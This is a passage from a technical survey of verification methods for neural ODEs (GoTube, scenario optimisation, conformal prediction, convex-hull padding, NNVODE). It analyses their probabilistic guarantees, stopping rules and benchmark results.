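The proof has another gap of the same kind. The caps require a bound on λ along the whole segment between x and x\*, which runs through the inside of the ball. The proof takes the bound for a single pair of points and applies it to every point in between.

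### What GoTube finally claims

The preprint and the conference version differ on what the theorem covers. In the preprint, Gruenbacher and colleagues define the true maximum over the whole input ball, so the theorem states that μm̄ bounds every distance with probability at least 1 − γ. In the conference version, they define it as the largest distance among any m points of the ball. If "any" includes every possible choice of points, x\* can be one of them, and the two definitions are equivalent. If the m points are random draws, the theorem is much weaker and covers only most inputs.

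Neubauer repeats the m-point definition in her 2023 dissertation, but when she compares the group's methods, she writes that the guarantee holds for every input in the ball. The cone example contradicts this final, stronger claim.

Her dissertation also changes the definition of Δλ. It is now the upper end of a confidence interval for the *mean* slope between x and a random input:

Δλ = (mean slope) + t · s/√(N − 1),

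where s is the standard deviation of the sampled slopes, N is the number of samples and t comes from Student's t-distribution. This removes the need for 105,000 slopes, but a limit on the mean is not a limit on individual slopes. For exponentially distributed slopes with N = 20,000 and γ = 0.01, this Δλ is 2% above the mean, and 36% of slopes exceed it. The 99.5% quantile is 5.3 times the mean. Adding samples does not help, because it only moves Δλ closer to the mean.

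The published experiments probably used the mean as well. The preprint's pseudocode already uses an "expected" slope, although its theorem uses the quantile. The longest run on the Dubins car also has a reported confidence of 99% with 20,000 samples. These make at most 10,000 separate pairs, less than a tenth of what the lemma requires.

### A stopping rule that counts the wrong caps

GoTube computes the probability in step 5 with SLR's formula, which doesn't account for the link between a cap's size and its position. In SLR, a climb often finds the maximum despite this error, but GoTube doesn't use climbs.

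In one example, a linear flow in twelve dimensions stretches one coordinate a hundredfold and leaves the others unchanged, and distance is Euclidean. F is the same for every input, so Δλ = 0 and every cap is valid. Most random inputs lie far from the stretched axis and get large caps, but these caps never reach the two inputs at the ends of that axis, which the flow carries farthest from the center.

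With μ = 1.1, the formula reaches 99% after roughly 1,300 samples. The largest sampled distance is then typically about 82% of the true maximum, so the reported radius is about a tenth too small. Only about 2% of runs would enclose the whole reachable set. With a first batch of 10,000 samples, as in the cartpole example from the instructions, that share rises to 15% and the radius is typically 3% too small.

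The radius can therefore be nearly right even when the confidence figure is almost meaningless. On a smooth flow, the distance changes slowly around its peak, so many samples come close to the maximum even though none reaches it. The radius may be good enough for a user who wants to estimate the tube's size, but it does not come with a 99% guarantee.

If this example used LRT-NG's metric, all the caps would have the same size and the formula would be correct, but the search would need about four trillion samples.

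### Results on the LRT-NG benchmarks

Gruenbacher and colleagues ran GoTube on seven of the nine LRT-NG benchmarks, with the same initial radii and time horizons. They used a workstation with one graphics processor, set μ = 1.1 and allowed each run up to an hour. The table compares the average volume of GoTube's enclosures at 99% confidence with the best result from the sound tools. The last column gives the ratio of widths, calculated as the n-th root of the ratio of volumes, where n is the dimension.

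| System (dimensions) | GoTube | Best sound tool | GoTube's width relative to that tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brusselator (2) | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ (Flow\*) | 0.94 |
| Van der Pol oscillator (2) | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ (Flow\*) | 1.00 |
| Dubins car (3) | 0.026 | 0.045 (Flow\*) | 0.83 |
| Robot arm (4) | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.9 × 10⁻¹¹ (LRT-NG) | 1.33 |
| Heart-cell membrane (2) | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ (LRT-NG) | 3.4 |
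| Cartpole, neural ODE controller (12) | 1.2 × 10⁻³³ | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ (LRT-NG) | 0.29 |
| Cartpole, LTC controller (12) | 4.9 × 10⁻³⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻³³ (LRT-NG) | 0.47 |

On the first neural controller, GoTube's volume is about 3.25 million times smaller than LRT-NG's. Its enclosures are therefore about 3.5 times narrower in each direction, since 3.5 is the twelfth root of 3.25 million. This is still a large improvement, but an expected one, because GoTube measures real trajectories and adds a 10% margin, while LRT-NG has to enclose every state it cannot rule out.

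LRT-NG's wins are more surprising. Gruenbacher and colleagues attribute GoTube's weaker results on small systems with short horizons to μ, which they say would need to be closer to 1. But GoTube's volume on the two-dimensional heart-cell model is 11.6 times LRT-NG's, and removing the 10% margin altogether would reduce it by only 17%.

The shape of the enclosure is a more likely cause. GoTube's m̄ is the distance from the centre to an actual trajectory, so at any given time a sound enclosure with the same centre and shape can't have a smaller radius. If GoTube had used LRT-NG's metric, its volume could therefore have been at most 1.21 times LRT-NG's. GoTube probably used round balls on this system, while LRT-NG used thin ellipsoids.

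For the robot arm, Gruenbacher and colleagues also broke down the averages by time and tried larger input balls.

| Initial radius | Period (s) | LRT-NG | GoTube, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0–3.5 | 8.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.005 | 3.5–40 | 3.1 × 10⁻¹² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.005 | 10–40 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 0.05 | 0–2.5 | 9.4 × 10⁻³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.5 | 0–0.1 | 2.26 | 0.45 |

LRT-NG's advantage comes entirely from the first 3.5 seconds, which account for about 96% of its average volume over the 40 seconds. After ten seconds, GoTube's enclosures are 2.8 times narrower than LRT-NG's. When the input ball is ten times larger, they are 3.9 times narrower over the first 2.5 seconds, because LRT-NG's overestimates grow with the size of the ball.

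The results at different confidence levels give a rough check on the sampling. With the LTC controller, the average volume was 2.6 × 10⁻³⁷ at 90% confidence and 4.9 × 10⁻³⁷ at 99%, which corresponds to a 5% larger radius. Both runs used the same μ, so the 99% run must have sampled trajectories about 5% farther out. The 90% run therefore underestimated the maximum by at least that much, about half of its safety margin.

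None of these experiments measured how often a tube fails to contain a reachable state. Smaller volumes are an advantage only if the tubes are valid, because a tool that underestimates the reachable set would also do well in the comparison. Repeated runs on linear systems, where the true radius is known, would be a simple test of the stated confidence.

### Longer horizons

GoTube's advantage is clearest over long horizons. When Gruenbacher and colleagues extended both neural cartpole benchmarks to ten seconds, GoTube produced finite bounds with μ = 1.1 and 95% confidence, while every other tool they tested produced infinite or undefined values.

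| Controller | Horizon | LRT-NG | GoTube | Radius of a ball with GoTube's volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE | 1 s | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ | 8.8 × 10⁻³⁴ | 0.0017 |
| Neural ODE | 10 s | Blow-up | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.026 |
| LTC | 0.35 s | 4.5 × 10⁻³³ | 4.9 × 10⁻³⁷ | 0.0009 |
| LTC | 10 s | Blow-up | 8.7 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.021 |

The initial radius was 0.0001, so the average ten-second enclosure for the neural ODE controller is as large as a ball about 260 times as wide as the input ball. Most of this growth must be real, because the reported radius is only 10% larger than the distance of a trajectory that GoTube computed. (A round ball may still be much larger than the reachable set in directions where the flow stretches less.)

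On the Dubins car, the tubes from LRT-NG, Flow\* and CAPD blew up at about 20 seconds. With 20,000 samples and an hour of computation, GoTube produced a tube that stayed tight for the full 40 seconds of the test.

A last experiment varied μ on three new models whose controllers or dynamics are continuous-time recurrent networks, a kind of neural ODE. One controller stabilises an unstable linear system, another balances a pendulum, and the third model is a 16-dimensional network trained to reproduce recorded data. Larger values of μ cut the running time, which reached several hours for the tightest tubes on the linear system. On the 16-dimensional network, the largest volume was about 80 times the smallest, which is only a 1.3-fold difference in radius.

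### Limits the developers acknowledge

Gruenbacher and colleagues list several limits:

- The number of samples tends to blow up as γ approaches 0 or μ approaches 1.
- The dimension of the system and the type of numerical solver affect performance exponentially.
- GoTube isn't yet suitable for stochastic differential equations, in which the motion itself is random.

The GoTube paper argues that the growth in samples is less of a problem than the overestimates of sound tools, because GoTube outperformed those tools in all cases, but its table contains two exceptions. More importantly, the twelve-dimensional runs finished within an hour at μ = 1.1, when equal-sized caps would have required trillions of samples. The stopping rule must have relied on large caps around inputs with small distances, and these caps inflate its confidence. The runs therefore don't show that a valid 99% guarantee can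 be computed in practical time in twelve dimensions.

As in SLR, γ does not cover solver error, but this is minor compared with the problems with the caps because the released program uses an error tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰.

Neubauer suggests using GoTube to check a controller before deployment, and LRT-NG to detect unsafe states while the controller runs and switch to a safe backup controller. She notes that LRT-NG is still too slow to do this in real time.

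### TubeDAgger

*TubeDAgger*, an October 2025 paper that Neubauer co-wrote, applies GoTube's tubes to imitation learning, in which a novice controller learns from an expert's actions. The novice controls the system for part of the training, and the expert takes over when the novice gets into trouble. An earlier method, LazyDAgger, trains a separate classifier to predict when this will happen. TubeDAgger replaces the classifier with a tube around the expert's trajectories, computed once before training.

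At each moment, the program measures how far the current state is from the centre of the tube. The expert takes over when this distance exceeds a chosen fraction of the tube's radius, such as 0.8, and returns control when it falls below a smaller fraction, such as 0.5. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching.

The table compares TubeDAgger on four simulated tasks with LazyDAgger and with EnsembleDAgger, which measures disagreement among several networks. It shows the median reward over five runs and the mean number of switches between novice and expert before the novice solved the task.

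| Task | Reward: Lazy | Reward: Ensemble | Reward: Tube | Switches: Lazy | Switches: Ensemble | Switches: Tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walker ("ant") | 8,013 | 8,066 | 7,740 | 242 | 220 | 187 |
| Two-legged runner ("halfcheetah") | 10,197 | 10,790 | 9,135 | 536 | 109 | 84 |
| Double pendulum | 8,651 | 8,666 | 9,360 | 2,327 | 0 | 0 |
| Single pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,426 | 284 | 32 |

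TubeDAgger never needed more switches than the other methods, and on the single pendulum it needed far fewer. On the walker, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Lemmel and colleagues report that the reward stayed the same, but on the runner TubeDAgger's reward was 10% lower than LazyDAgger's and 15% lower than EnsembleDAgger's. An appendix gives different switch counts for the same tasks, such as 10 instead of 187 for TubeDAgger on the walker, but TubeDAgger also has the lowest counts in the appendix.

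They also say the method has no thresholds that need tuning for each task. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 worked reasonably well throughout, but with 0.9 and 1.0, which let the novice continue up to the edge of the tube, the reward on the single pendulum fell to about 510 out of 1,000. The method therefore depends on intervening before the novice reaches the edge.

Computing a tube took between ten minutes and three hours, depending on the dimension. Lemmel and colleagues set γ = 0.2, so the nominal confidence was only 80%. They give μ as 1.1 in the main text but 1.0 in the appendix, and GoTube's theorem excludes μ = 1.0.

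These weaknesses matter little for deciding when to call the expert. A tube that is slightly too small only brings the expert in sooner, and the experiments test the resulting behaviour directly. In an appendix, Lemmel and colleagues also propose certifying a trained novice as being as safe as the expert if the novice's tube lies inside the expert's. Containment does not prove this even if both tubes are valid, because the expert's tube may contain unsafe states that the expert never visits. The certificate would also need a proof that the expert's whole tube is safe.

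## Scenario bounds and convex hulls: other guarantees from samples

SLR and GoTube both look for the farthest reachable state, and they use most of their samples to rule out a narrow peak in distance between sampled trajectories. Scenario reachability avoids that work by allowing a small share of inputs to lead to states outside the enclosure. Convex-hull methods still aim to enclose every reachable state, but they wrap the sampled end states in a shape that fits them more closely than a ball. Both approaches were designed for general dynamical systems. The original scenario paper doesn't test any neural networks, while the convex-hull papers include neural network controllers, one of them in continuous time.

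### Covering all but a fraction of the inputs

Devonport and Arcak (2020), in *Estimating Reachable Sets with Scenario Optimization*, treat the input as random, with a probability distribution over the input set that the user chooses. The user also chooses a fraction ε, and the method returns a set that, with confidence 1 − γ, contains the end state of a random input with probability at least 1 − ε.

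The simplest such set is a ball around the centre's end state whose radius is the largest of N sampled distances. Let q be the distance that a random input exceeds with probability ε. If the ball leaves out more than a fraction ε, its radius is below q, so all N samples ended closer than q. Each does so with probability 1 − ε, and all of them do with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. This is at most γ if

N ≥ ln γ / ln(1 − ε).

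For ε = γ = 0.01, N is 459. N does not depend on the dimension, because the argument uses only the ranking of the distances. In twelve dimensions, SLR may need four trillion samples for its stronger guarantee at μ = 1.1.

The derivation also doesn't need a Lipschitz constant or an invertible flow, so it works for general neural ODEs. If 459 random perturbations of an image all leave its label unchanged, then with 99% confidence at least 99% of such perturbations do.

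The same argument applies to GoTube, because its radius is never smaller than the largest sampled distance. With 20,000 samples, as in its longest Dubins car run, the ball at any one time covers all but at most 0.023% of the surface inputs with 99% confidence, if the user fixes the number of samples in advance. This guarantee is much weaker than the one GoTube states, but it has a valid proof.

A more flexible shape needs more samples. Devonport and Arcak fit the smallest ellipsoid that contains all the sampled end states, which is a convex optimisation problem. For a shape with k adjustable numbers, their bound is

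N ≥ (1/ε) · e/(e − 1) · (ln(1/γ) + k).

For an ellipsoid in n dimensions, k = n(n + 1)/2 + n. In twelve dimensions, k is 90, and setting ε = γ = 0.01 requires 14,967 samples.

Devonport and Arcak tested the method on a model of a powered leg brace that helps its user stand up. The model has six states and twelve parameters that depend on the user's weight, which varied by 5%. For ε = 0.05 and a failure probability of one in a billion, the bound requires 1,510 simulations. These took 76 minutes, and fitting the ellipsoids took 24 seconds. They then ran 46,052 further simulations to measure the coverage. At the three times they checked, the ellipsoids contained between 99.3% and 99.7% of the end states, well above the guaranteed 95%.

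### Why this does not rule out an adversary

The excluded 1% may contain exactly the inputs an adversary would choose. Take an image with 3,072 pixel values, the size used in CIFAR-10, and a class score that is a linear function of them. A random perturbation of length δ₀ typically changes the score by about 1/√3,072, or 1/55, of the worst case. The largest drop among 459 random perturbations is typically about 5% of the worst case. The scenario guarantee is correct, because very few random perturbations cause a larger drop, but an attacker who computes one gradient can cause a drop almost 20 times as large.

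Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, calculate how much a fraction ε can hide. Scale the input ball to radius 1, and let h(x) be positive when the end state of x lies outside the enclosure. Suppose all that is known about h is that it has Lipschitz constant L. It could then be a cone-shaped spike, h(x) = a − L‖x‖, which is positive only within a distance a/L of its tip. That region makes up a fraction (a/L)ⁿ of the ball. Setting this equal to ε gives a spike of height

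a = L · ε^(1/n).

For ε = 0.01, the height is 0.1L in two dimensions but 0.68L in twelve. Reducing it to 0.1L in twelve dimensions requires ε = 10⁻¹², for which the formula for N gives 4.6 trillion samples at γ = 0.01. The advantage over SLR disappears if the bound must hold for every input.

Dietrich and colleagues conclude that turning a scenario bound into a certain one is rarely worthwhile. The conversion requires a known Lipschitz constant and exponentially many samples, and a user who has both could get a sound bound directly by spacing the samples evenly. A scenario bound is therefore useful against sensor noise with a known distribution, but not against deliberate attacks.

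### Fresh tests and conformal prediction

The holdout method, which Dietrich and colleagues recommend, gives the same kind of guarantee for a set built in any way at all. The user runs M fresh random inputs and counts how many end outside the set. If none do, the 459-sample formula applies with M in place of N. If k do, the bound on the missed fraction is the ε that solves

Σ C(M, j) εʲ (1 − ε)ᴹ⁻ʲ = γ, summed over j from 0 to k,

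where C(M, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the M inputs.

For a six-state quadrotor, they built a set from 1,000 simulations and tested it on 2,000 more. With γ = 10⁻⁹, their method gave ε = 0.019 in under a minute. An earlier method, which refits the set once for each sample with that sample left out, gave ε = 0.051 and took five and a half hours.

The holdout method can also cover a whole reachtube by counting a trajectory as a failure if it leaves the tube at any of the chosen times. Unlike SLR and GoTube, it needs no correction for the number of time points. In a test on a two-dimensional linear system, 138 of 1,500 trajectories left the tube, so ε was 0.144.

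Conformal prediction bounds a model's prediction error by ranking errors on sample inputs. The user records the model's error on N calibration inputs. The error on a new input from the same distribution is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 errors, so it exceeds all the others with probability at most 1/(N + 1). With 99 calibration inputs, the largest calibration error therefore bounds the error on a new input with probability at least 99%.

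This needs fewer samples than the scenario bound because the 99% is an average over possible calibration sets. A set of 99 inputs has a probability of 1 − 0.99⁹⁹, or 63%, of giving a bound valid for at least 99% of all inputs. Raising this probability to 99% takes 459 inputs, the same number as the scenario bound.

*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) compares conformal prediction with a form of scenario optimisation that discards some samples to shrink the set. For balls, discarding the largest distance leaves the second largest as the radius, which is also a conformal bound. With one sample discarded, 99% coverage at 99% confidence requires 662 samples.

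Recent work applies conformal prediction to systems with learned parts:

- *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) combines it with neural network reachability for systems that have known dynamics but perceive their surroundings through a neural network.
- *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) estimates a model from data and calibrates its error on recorded trajectories.
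- *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) puts an error bound around each state that a learned model predicts, so that a neural network verifier can check the resulting sets for safety.

These methods account for an error that LRT-NG, SLR and GoTube do not. If a neural ODE is a learned model of a physical system, even a perfect enclosure of its states may miss the states of the real system. Conformal prediction can bound the difference between the model and the system, but only for random inputs like those in the calibration data.

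Calibrating separate bounds for each time step takes many more trajectories than using the largest error over all steps as a single score. For 99% coverage over 50 steps, the simplest correction for separate bounds allows each step a failure probability of 0.02%, which requires at least 4,999 calibration trajectories, compared with 99 for the single score.

### Padding the convex hull

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them. In *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, Lew and Pavone (2020) estimate the reachable set with the convex hull of the sampled end states. This estimate is usually slightly too small. They prove that it converges to the convex hull of the reachable set as the number of samples grows, but give no error bound for a finite number of samples.

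Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, add such a bound by padding the hull, enlarging it by a fixed width in every direction. Suppose every input on the surface of the input ball lies within a distance s of a sample, and Λ is a proven limit on the stretching factor over the ball. Then a padding of Λs is enough to cover the reachable set. The set's boundary comes from surface inputs, each of which leads to an end state within Λs of a sampled one. The padded hull therefore contains the boundary and, because it is convex, everything inside it.

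With random samples, s is uncertain. Lew and colleagues therefore cover the surface with D small balls of radius s/2. If each ball receives a sample, every surface input is within s of one. If a sample lands in any given ball with probability at least p, the chance that some ball stays empty after N samples is at most

D(1 − p)ᴺ.

The balls are fixed before sampling, so this formula avoids the error in the stopping rules of SLR and GoTube.

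They tested the method on a linear system with two states and a controller made of two layers of five ReLU neurons. The system moves in discrete steps, so it is not a neural ODE. They sampled 1,400 random inputs on the edge of the input rectangle and padded the convex hull of the outputs by 0.02. If the map from inputs to outputs has a Lipschitz constant of 1, as they assumed, the padded hull encloses the reachable set with probability at least 99.99%. The padded hulls were tighter than the enclosures from ReachLP, a sound tool, whose overestimates grew over the nine steps.

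Unpadded hulls were also more accurate than GoTube-style balls around the same samples and took about as long to compute. This comparison tests only the shape of the enclosure, because Lew and colleagues did not use GoTube's rule for choosing the number of samples. Their guarantee also assumes that every point on the boundary of the reachable set is reached from the boundary of the input set. This always holds for the flow of a neural ODE, but it may fail for a discrete-time system with a ReLU controller, because such a system may fold its input set.

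### A smaller padding for smooth surfaces

Padding by Λs is wasteful if the surface is smooth. Between neighbouring samples, the reachable set then bulges only slightly beyond the hull, by an amount proportional to s². Lew, Bonalli and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set*, prove that the error is at most

½ (Λ/r + H) s².

The radius r is that of a ball that can roll along the whole surface of the input set, inside and outside. For an input ball, r = δ₀. H is a Lipschitz constant of the deformation gradient F, so it limits how quickly F changes from one starting point to another.

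The theorem requires a connected input set with a smooth boundary, samples on that boundary, and a continuously differentiable map whose derivative has full rank. The flow of a neural ODE with tanh activations meets the conditions on the map because F is always invertible. Boxes do not qualify as input sets because they have corners, and ReLU networks generally fail the conditions on the map because their derivatives are discontinuous.

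The two-dimensional linear system from the earlier sections shows the difference. At t = 1 with δ₀ = 0.1, Λ is 1.558, and H is zero because F is the same for every input. With 32 evenly spaced inputs on the circle, s is 0.0098.

| Enclosure | Padding | Area relative to the reachable set |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest ball around the centre's end state | None | 18 |
| Hull padded by Λs | 0.0153 | 3.4 |
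| Hull padded by the smooth bound | 0.00075 | 1.1 |

The gain is far larger in high dimensions. Suppose a twelve-dimensional linear flow stretches all directions equally and the user accepts a padding of 10% of the reachable set's radius. The rule Λs then requires s = δ₀/10, which takes at least 860 billion samples. The smooth bound allows s = 0.45δ₀, which takes at least about 72,000.

For a nonlinear flow, the hard part is finding H, because a sound padding needs a proven bound on the flow's second derivatives over the whole input ball. Interval arithmetic would probably overestimate these derivatives even more than it overestimates Λ.

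The test closest to a neural ODE is in *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets* (Lew, Bonalli and Pavone, 2023). It concerns systems of the form dx/dt = f(x) + w(t), where w(t) is an unknown disturbance of limited size. Sampling such disturbances at random works badly, because they can change at every moment. Lew and colleagues instead sample directions d. For each one, they start at the surface input whose outward normal is d, and integrate a second vector p alongside the state:

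dp/dt = −(∂f/∂x)ᵀ p, with p(0) = d.

At each moment, the disturbance is the one that pushes the state farthest in the direction of p. If f is smooth and the sets of inputs and disturbances are convex and suitably smooth, the convex hull of the end states over all directions equals the convex hull of the reachable set.

Their test system has two states and a neural network controller, so it amounts to a neural ODE with a disturbance. They used 1,000 directions, and none of 100,000 trajectories with random disturbances left the resulting hulls. Hulls built from randomly disturbed trajectories instead had errors orders of magnitude larger.

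### From coverage to distance

The strongest recent result connects the fraction of inputs that a set misses with the distance by which it misses them. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, assume a smooth input set and a Lipschitz constant L for f. For uniform sampling from an input ball, they prove that the probability of ending within a distance r of any given reachable state is at least

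(r / (2e^(LT) δ₀))ⁿ.

If a set misses a smaller fraction than this, no reachable state is farther than r from it. In two dimensions, a set that misses up to 1% of the inputs is therefore within about 0.2·e^(LT)·δ₀ of every reachable state. In twelve dimensions, the same formula gives 1.36·e^(LT)·δ₀, which is outside the theorem's range. That bound would also be useless, because the Lipschitz bound alone puts every reachable state within e^(LT)·δ₀ of the centre's end state.

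They also prove that a number of samples proportional to (e^(LT)δ₀/r)ⁿ, up to a logarithmic factor, is enough to come within r of every reachable state. This growth rate matches their lower bound for independent samples, but the constants differ so much that in twelve dimensions the sufficient number is more than 100 billion times the necessary one.

The lower bound does not cover methods that choose new inputs based on earlier results. Liu and colleagues therefore tested one such method, Lew and Pavone's adversarial sampling, on simulated robot arms with two, three and four joints. This method adjusts the inputs to find more informative end states. The table uses their fitted error rates to show how many times more samples are needed to halve the error.

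| State dimensions | Uniform sampling | Adversarial sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 7 |
| 6 | 27 | 13 |
| 8 | 65 | 23 |

Liu and colleagues write that adversarial sampling improves the constants but not the scaling. In their fits, however, adversarial sampling also makes the error fall at a faster rate in all three cases. Each added joint still makes halving the error harder with either method.

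## NNVODE and later tools: propagating zonotopes, star sets and Taylor models

Later work on sound bounds used different set shapes from LRT-NG. In 2022, Diego Manzanas Lopez and three colleagues at Vanderbilt University presented NNVODE in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, describing it as the first deterministic verifier for general neural ODEs. LRT-NG, SLR and GoTube bound only the ODE, so none of them can certify a classifier that has convolutions before the ODE and a scoring layer after it.

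NNVODE works through the model one layer at a time. It encloses the outputs of the first layer, uses that enclosure as the input set of the second, and repeats this through the last layer. If the enclosure computed at each layer is sound, the final one contains every output the model can produce from the original input set.

NNVODE propagates star sets through ordinary layers and linear ODE blocks. For nonlinear ODE blocks, it uses zonotopes and runs the calculation in CORA, the toolbox that Liang and colleagues used to propagate the faces of a box.

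### The two set types

In symbols, a zonotope with centre c and vectors g₁, …, g_p, its generators, contains every point

c + β₁g₁ + … + β_p g_p, with each β between −1 and 1.

The zonotope with centre (0, 0) and generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) is a square of area 4. Adding a third generator, (1, 1), stretches the square along a diagonal into a hexagon of area 12. The smallest box around the hexagon has area 16.

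Zonotopes are convenient for linear ODEs because the two operations these ODEs need, linear maps and addition, are exact. A matrix M maps a zonotope with centre c and generators gᵢ to one with centre Mc and generators Mgᵢ. The sum of two zonotopes has the sum of their centres as its centre and keeps the generators of both.

A star set has the same form, but its coefficients α satisfy a list of linear inequalities, Pα ≤ q, instead of separate ranges. The inequalities help with ReLU layers. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1] and y = max(0, x). The exact set of pairs (x, y) is a bent line from (−1, 0) through (0, 0) to (1, 1). The approximate star method encloses it in the triangle with these three corners. As a star set, the triangle has centre (0, 0), generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the constraints

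α₂ ≥ 0, α₂ ≥ α₁, α₂ ≤ (α₁ + 1)/2.

The triangle has area 0.5. Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so any zonotope that contains the triangle has an area of at least 1 and includes pairs that the constraints exclude.

This precision takes more computation. Finding the range of a coordinate takes a sum of absolute values for a zonotope but a linear program for a star set. The exact star method also keeps the two straight pieces of the bent line as separate sets, so k neurons that can switch between zero and positive output may produce 2ᵏ sets. NNV, the tool that NNVODE extends, starts with a loose approximation, tightens it if the proof fails, and tries the exact method last, according to its entry in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

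NNVODE has to convert between star sets and zonotopes where an ordinary layer meets a nonlinear ODE block. Converting the block's output zonotope to a star set is exact, because a zonotope is already a star set with the constraints −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1. Converting a star set to a zonotope at the block's input may enlarge the set, because a zonotope cannot store constraints such as α₂ ≥ α₁.

### One zonotope step through a nonlinear ODE

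CORA's basic method goes back to Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization*. It replaces f with a linear function for one short step and treats the error as an unknown extra input. A small neural ODE shows how:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 4 tanh(x₂), dx₂/dt = −x₂.

Near 0, this is the two-dimensional linear system of the earlier sections. Both coordinates start in [−0.1, 0.1], and the step is h = 0.1.

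1. Linearise f at the centre of the set. The Jacobian at 0 is A = [[−1, 4], [0, −1]].
2. Propagate the zonotope with the matrix e^(Ah). The generators (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) become (0.0905, 0) and (0.0362, 0.0905).
3. Bound the remainder, the part of f that the linear function leaves out. It is at most half the largest second derivative times the square of the distance from the centre. The second derivative of 4 tanh(x₂) is at most 0.789 on this set, so the remainder is at most ½ · 0.789 · 0.1² = 0.0039.
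4. Add the effect of the remainder. Over the step, it can move x₁ by at most 0.0039 · (1 − e^(−0.1)) = 0.00038, which gives a third generator, (0.00038, 0).
5. Reduce the number of generators if it exceeds a chosen limit.

Step 3 is circular, because the bound on the remainder must hold for all states reached during the time step, and those states depend on the remainder. Althoff and colleagues fix an acceptable bound in advance. If the computed bound is larger, they split the zonotope in two by halving one generator, then repeat the time step for each half. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) instead enlarges the assumed bound until it contains the computed one.

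The method works best on small sets. Doubling the input box in the example makes the remainder bound nearly eight times as large, since both the squared distance and the second derivative grow. As in LRT-NG, a wide set produces larger errors, which widen the set further.

Step 5 brings back the wrapping effect. A common rule, due to Antoine Girard, keeps some generators and replaces the others with the smallest box around them. In the example, boxing only the new generator adds no area, because it already lies along an axis. Boxing all three makes the area 40% larger.

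How much boxing enlarges the enclosure also depends on how the flow transforms the set next. A segment with the single generator (1, 1) lies along the vertical axis after a 45-degree turn, and its half-widths then add up to 1.41. If the tool boxes the segment before the turn, the half-widths after the turn add up to 2.83. *RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) uses the next step's matrix to estimate this enlargement for each generator. Where the estimate is high, it stretches the remaining generators to cover the surplus one instead of boxing it. On eleven nonlinear scenarios in CORA, its enclosures were tighter than those of the best single reduction rule in almost all cases, and it took about 10% longer to run. Since NNVODE relies on CORA, it could adopt the same rule.

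### Comparison with GoTube and other tools

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues first compared CORA's methods to choose one. On a damped oscillator with two states, plain zonotopes with a fixed step took 34 seconds. The tightest alternative, which describes sets with polynomials and adapts its step, took 654 seconds for a barely visible improvement. With two extra dimensions, plain zonotopes took 441 seconds, and every alternative exceeded the two-hour limit. They used plain zonotopes from then on.

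They then compared NNVODE with Flow\*, GoTube and JuliaReach, a toolbox that used Taylor models on the nonlinear models. The fixed-point attractor network has five states. The cartpole comes from the LRT-NG benchmarks and is presumably one of the twelve-dimensional neural ones. Its initial radius is 0.0001, while the other rows use 0.01. Times are in seconds.

| Model | Horizon | Flow\* | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
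|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral | 10 | 4.0 | No result | 10.2 | 8.0 |
| Nonlinear spiral | 10 | Time-out | 106.4 | 58.9 | 47.4 |
| Fixed-point attractor | 0.5 | Time-out | 13.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Fixed-point attractor | 10 | Time-out | 140.2 | 28.4 | 7.5 |
| Cartpole | 0.1 | Time-out | 183.0 | 3.2 | 67.9 |
| Cartpole | 1 | Time-out | 1,590.9 | 13.8 | 404.3 |
| Cartpole | 2 | Time-out | 3,065.7 | 35.5 | 834.7 |

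JuliaReach and NNVODE both computed reachable sets for the full two seconds of the cartpole benchmark, whereas LRT-NG could not go much beyond one second on its neural cartpoles. The paper plots the sets but doesn't give their volumes. In the plots, JuliaReach's sets were the smallest on every benchmark except the linear spiral, and GoTube's were the largest in most cases.

GoTube's poor results are surprising because in its own paper it had the smallest volumes on most benchmarks. The settings explain part of the difference. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran GoTube with μ = 1.5, while its developers had used 1.1. In twelve dimensions, this change can make the volume about 41 times as large ((1.5/1.1)¹² ≈ 41). The hardware listed for the test computer also doesn't include a graphics processor, which GoTube's developers had used. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say that they were not experts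 on every tool and tried only three to five parameter combinations for each.

The timed tools also give different guarantees. JuliaReach and NNVODE prove their bounds, while GoTube, run with γ = 0.01, gives a weakly supported confidence of 99%. In most of these tests GoTube was neither faster nor tighter, so users would not have had to give up speed or tightness to get a proof. This result holds only for the settings used and for horizons of up to ten seconds on the small models and two seconds on the cartpole. For the ten-second cartpole runs, there were no sound bounds to compare with GoTube's tubes.

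### A car controller and image classifiers

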